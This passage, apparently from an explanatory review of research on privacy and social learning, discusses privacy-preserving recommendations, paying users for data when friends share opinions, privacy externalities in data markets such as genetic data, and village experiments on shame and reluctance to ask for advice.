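At these odds, varied budgets are still slower than a fixed ε of 1, and they become faster only at odds of several hundred thousand to 1.

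### What the speed-up depends on

Much of the delay arises because the platform asks employees for recommendations, which take everyone else's reports into account. The platform could instead ask employees whether their own experience was good or bad and add the same kind of noise, with the threshold fixed at zero. This satisfies the same privacy guarantee, and each report would be right 74 per cent of the time, no matter how confident the group had become. The group would then need about 21 reports instead of 190. Liu and Rahimian compare their method with exact signals but not with this alternative.

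Gaussian signals also make the comparison more favourable to noise. Extreme Gaussian signals are very rare, so employees almost never contradict a popular view. If strong contrary signals were more common, the group would learn faster without noise.

The privacy guarantee is weaker than ordinary local differential privacy because it gives less protection to larger differences between signals, as Papachristou and Rahimian's one-unit guarantee does. The software also must read each employee's signal to decide how often to flip her recommendation, so employees have to trust it with the information they want to hide.

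Finally, the model assumes that an employee's decision to take part does not depend on her experience. If people who struggled with the tool were more likely to stay silent, the reports would be biased and silence would be revealing. In *(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure*, Bénabou and Vellodi (2025) study people who decide whether to add their experiences to a public record. In their model, people disclose only extreme experiences, and a lack of feedback is bad news.

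### Paying for data when friends talk

A company can also pay people to report. In *Impact of Social Learning on Privacy-Preserving Data Collection*, Akbay, Wang and Zhang (2019) consider a collector who wants to know, for example, whether a film is good. Each user has a private opinion that is more likely to be right than wrong, and also hears noisy versions of her friends' opinions. All users then answer "yes" or "no", or decline to answer. They answer at the same time and only the collector sees the answers, so no cascade can form.

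The collector cannot check the answers against the truth, so it pays users who agree with the majority of the others. Each user maximizes her expected payment minus her privacy cost, which rises with the ε of her report. This ε measures only what the report reveals about her own opinion.

Akbay and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, every user follows one of two strategies. She either reports her own opinion through randomised response or gives an answer that does not depend on it, which loses her no privacy. In the equilibrium that the payments are designed to produce, she repeats her friends' view if a large enough majority of them agree, and otherwise reports her own through randomised response. If she learns her friends' opinions without noise, any majority is enough, so her own opinion matters only when they are tied. The noisier the opinions she receives, the larger the majority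 she needs.

Suppose each opinion is right 70 per cent of the time, and each user hears three friends perfectly. The majority view of the three is right 78 per cent of the time. A user who reported her own opinion with ε = 0.5 would be right only 55 per cent of the time. Repeating her friends' majority view therefore gives the collector better information with no loss of privacy for her.

Hearing from friends can greatly reduce payments. Suppose 250 users have no friends, and their privacy cost is ε², as in the paper's simulations. With ε = 0.5, the collector reaches the right conclusion 94 per cent of the time. Each user's privacy cost is only 0.25, but the expected payment is about 6.6. The payment must be high because a more truthful report only slightly improves a user's chance of matching the majority. A user who answered by tossing a coin would still receive about 6.0 on average. If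 every user instead hears three friends perfectly, the collector is almost certain to be right and can make the payments as small as it likes.

Akbay and colleagues ran simulations on random networks and on two real ones: 5,242 physicists linked by joint papers and a file-sharing network of 6,301 computers. On the random networks, having more friends reduced both privacy costs and payments. On the real networks, the collector could get accurate answers for small payments even when the signals were very noisy. These results depend on users choosing the intended equilibrium, but the same payments allow another in which everyone gives the same meaningless answer.

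### What friends reveal about one another

A report that reveals nothing private about its sender may still expose her friends. Akbay and colleagues leave this leak out of their calculation of privacy costs because they consider it negligible, arguing that an attacker would need to know who is friends with whom. For the worst leak to occur, the attacker would also have to know every other opinion the sender heard, and those opinions would have to be tied.

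This argument is reasonable for users with many friends, but not for those with few. A user who hears only one friend, and hears that friend perfectly, reports the friend's opinion. The collector then learns this opinion even if the friend declined to answer.

With three friends, the user's answer only partly hides each friend's opinion. Suppose the film is good and each opinion is again right 70 per cent of the time. The user answers "no" 51 per cent of the time if a particular friend disliked the film, and 9 per cent of the time if that friend liked it. For an observer who knows about the friendship, this is a likelihood ratio of 5.7, equivalent to an ε of about 1.7. If the friend's other friends also answer, their reports can reveal more. El Mrini and colleagues argued that observers of social networks often know who is friends with whom.

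Such leaks also affect the price of data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that people have less reason to protect their data once others have revealed information about them. They are then willing to sell it for less, and end up sharing too much.

Suppose two sisters each value the privacy of their genetic data at $100, and each sister's data reveals 80 per cent of what the other's would. If one sells, the other has only $20 of privacy left to protect, so she will accept slightly more than $20. The same is true of her sister, so a company can buy both sets of data for about $40, although the sisters lose privacy worth $200. If the data are worth $150 to the company, the sale leaves the three of them $50 worse off in total.

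Acemoglu and colleagues identify conditions under which closing such a market would make people better off overall. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. The researchers propose having a mediator handle data sharing.

Better privacy protection can also have unintended effects when people respond to it. In *Information Sharing and Privacy in Networks*, Gradwohl assumes that a fixed fraction of what each user shares is about other users. Making leaks less likely encourages everyone to share more, including about one another. If each person reveals something different, as when several friends post photographs of the same person, the extra sharing can leave users worse off. If they all reveal the same facts, such as someone's profile details, making leaks less likely helps users, but reducing how much they reveal about others harms them because it discourages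 them from sharing information that benefits everyone.

### Do people avoid asking questions?

Asking a question can also be revealing, because it suggests that the person doesn't know the answer. In *Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning*, Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2019) surveyed 122 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka about financial, farming and health advice. While 95 per cent had heard such advice from friends without asking, only 49 per cent had asked friends in their village for it. Of the 88 per cent who felt there was a limit to how often they could approach someone, 64 per cent said this was because they didn't want to seem weak or uninformed.

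The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,247 pairs of people in 70 other villages. One member of each pair, the seeker, had to guess which of two boxes contained a prize worth 180 rupees on average, more than a day's local wage. Each seeker was entitled to a few clues, each right 55 per cent of the time. The seeker could exchange these for another, usually larger, set by visiting the other member, the adviser, within three days.

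All participants took a short reasoning test beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned villages to different rules. In some villages, chance determined how many clues a seeker had, while in others, seekers with higher test scores got more. The researchers also told advisers their seeker's score in some villages but not in others. Advisers always knew the rules, but not how many clues the seeker had.

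The main analysis covers 452 seekers with low scores and few clues. The table shows the estimated share who visited their adviser.

| How seekers got their clues | Adviser not told the score | Adviser told the score |
|---|---|---|
| By chance | 20.9% | 7.3% |
| By test score | 9.4% | 18.2% |

When the number of clues depended on the score, asking for more clues suggested that a seeker had a low score. The researchers compared seekers with the same scores and numbers of clues, and found that visits fell by 55 per cent (p = 0.04).

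Asking revealed fairly little about a seeker's score. In these villages, 12.9 per cent of low scorers and 7.9 per cent of high scorers visited their adviser. An adviser who knew these rates would have lowered their estimate of the probability that a visitor had a high score from 53 to 41 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.5 in differential privacy. Designers would usually consider that fairly strong protection, yet the disclosure still deterred more than half of those who would otherwise have asked. The seekers may have expected their advisers to draw stronger conclusions.

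In villages where chance determined the clues, telling advisers the scores also reduced visits, by 65 per cent, though the evidence for this effect is weaker (p = 0.08). Asking could not reveal anything about ability here because the adviser already knew the score. Chandrasekhar and colleagues attribute the reluctance to shame, meaning discomfort at dealing with someone who already thinks poorly of you. Limiting what a question reveals would not remove this discomfort.

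This explanation does not fit the villages where clues depended on the score and advisers knew it. Shame should have discouraged visits there too, but visits were almost as common as in villages where chance determined the clues and advisers did not know the scores. The researchers suggest that not asking can look proud or unfriendly when an adviser knows that someone needs help. They proposed this after seeing the data and call it tentative.

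The reasons for not asking seemed to depend on the relationship. Among pairs who were not friends, linking clues to scores reduced visits by 13.9 percentage points from 18.2 per cent (p = 0.02). Among friends, visits fell by only 2.9 points from 25.9 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Friends usually know more about each other's abilities, so asking reveals less. Shame seemed to matter more between people of the same caste, where revealing the score reduced visits by 16.3 points from 20.1 per cent (p = 0.06).

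People had little to gain from asking, despite the size of the prize. Even replacing one clue with eight would have raised the chance of a correct guess only from 55 to 61 per cent, worth about 10 rupees on average. A slight reluctance could therefore have stopped people from asking. The experiment does not show how many would stay silent when the advice mattered more, such as before taking out a loan.

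How people receive information can affect what a question reveals. Farmers who call an advice line can ask without their neighbours knowing. After a public announcement, anyone who still has questions may seem slow to understand. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested this in India in 2016, when the government suddenly withdrew most banknotes from circulation. They informed every household in some villages and only five households in others. When everyone knew how the information had been distributed, informing more people led to fewer conversations and could leave villagers knowing less.
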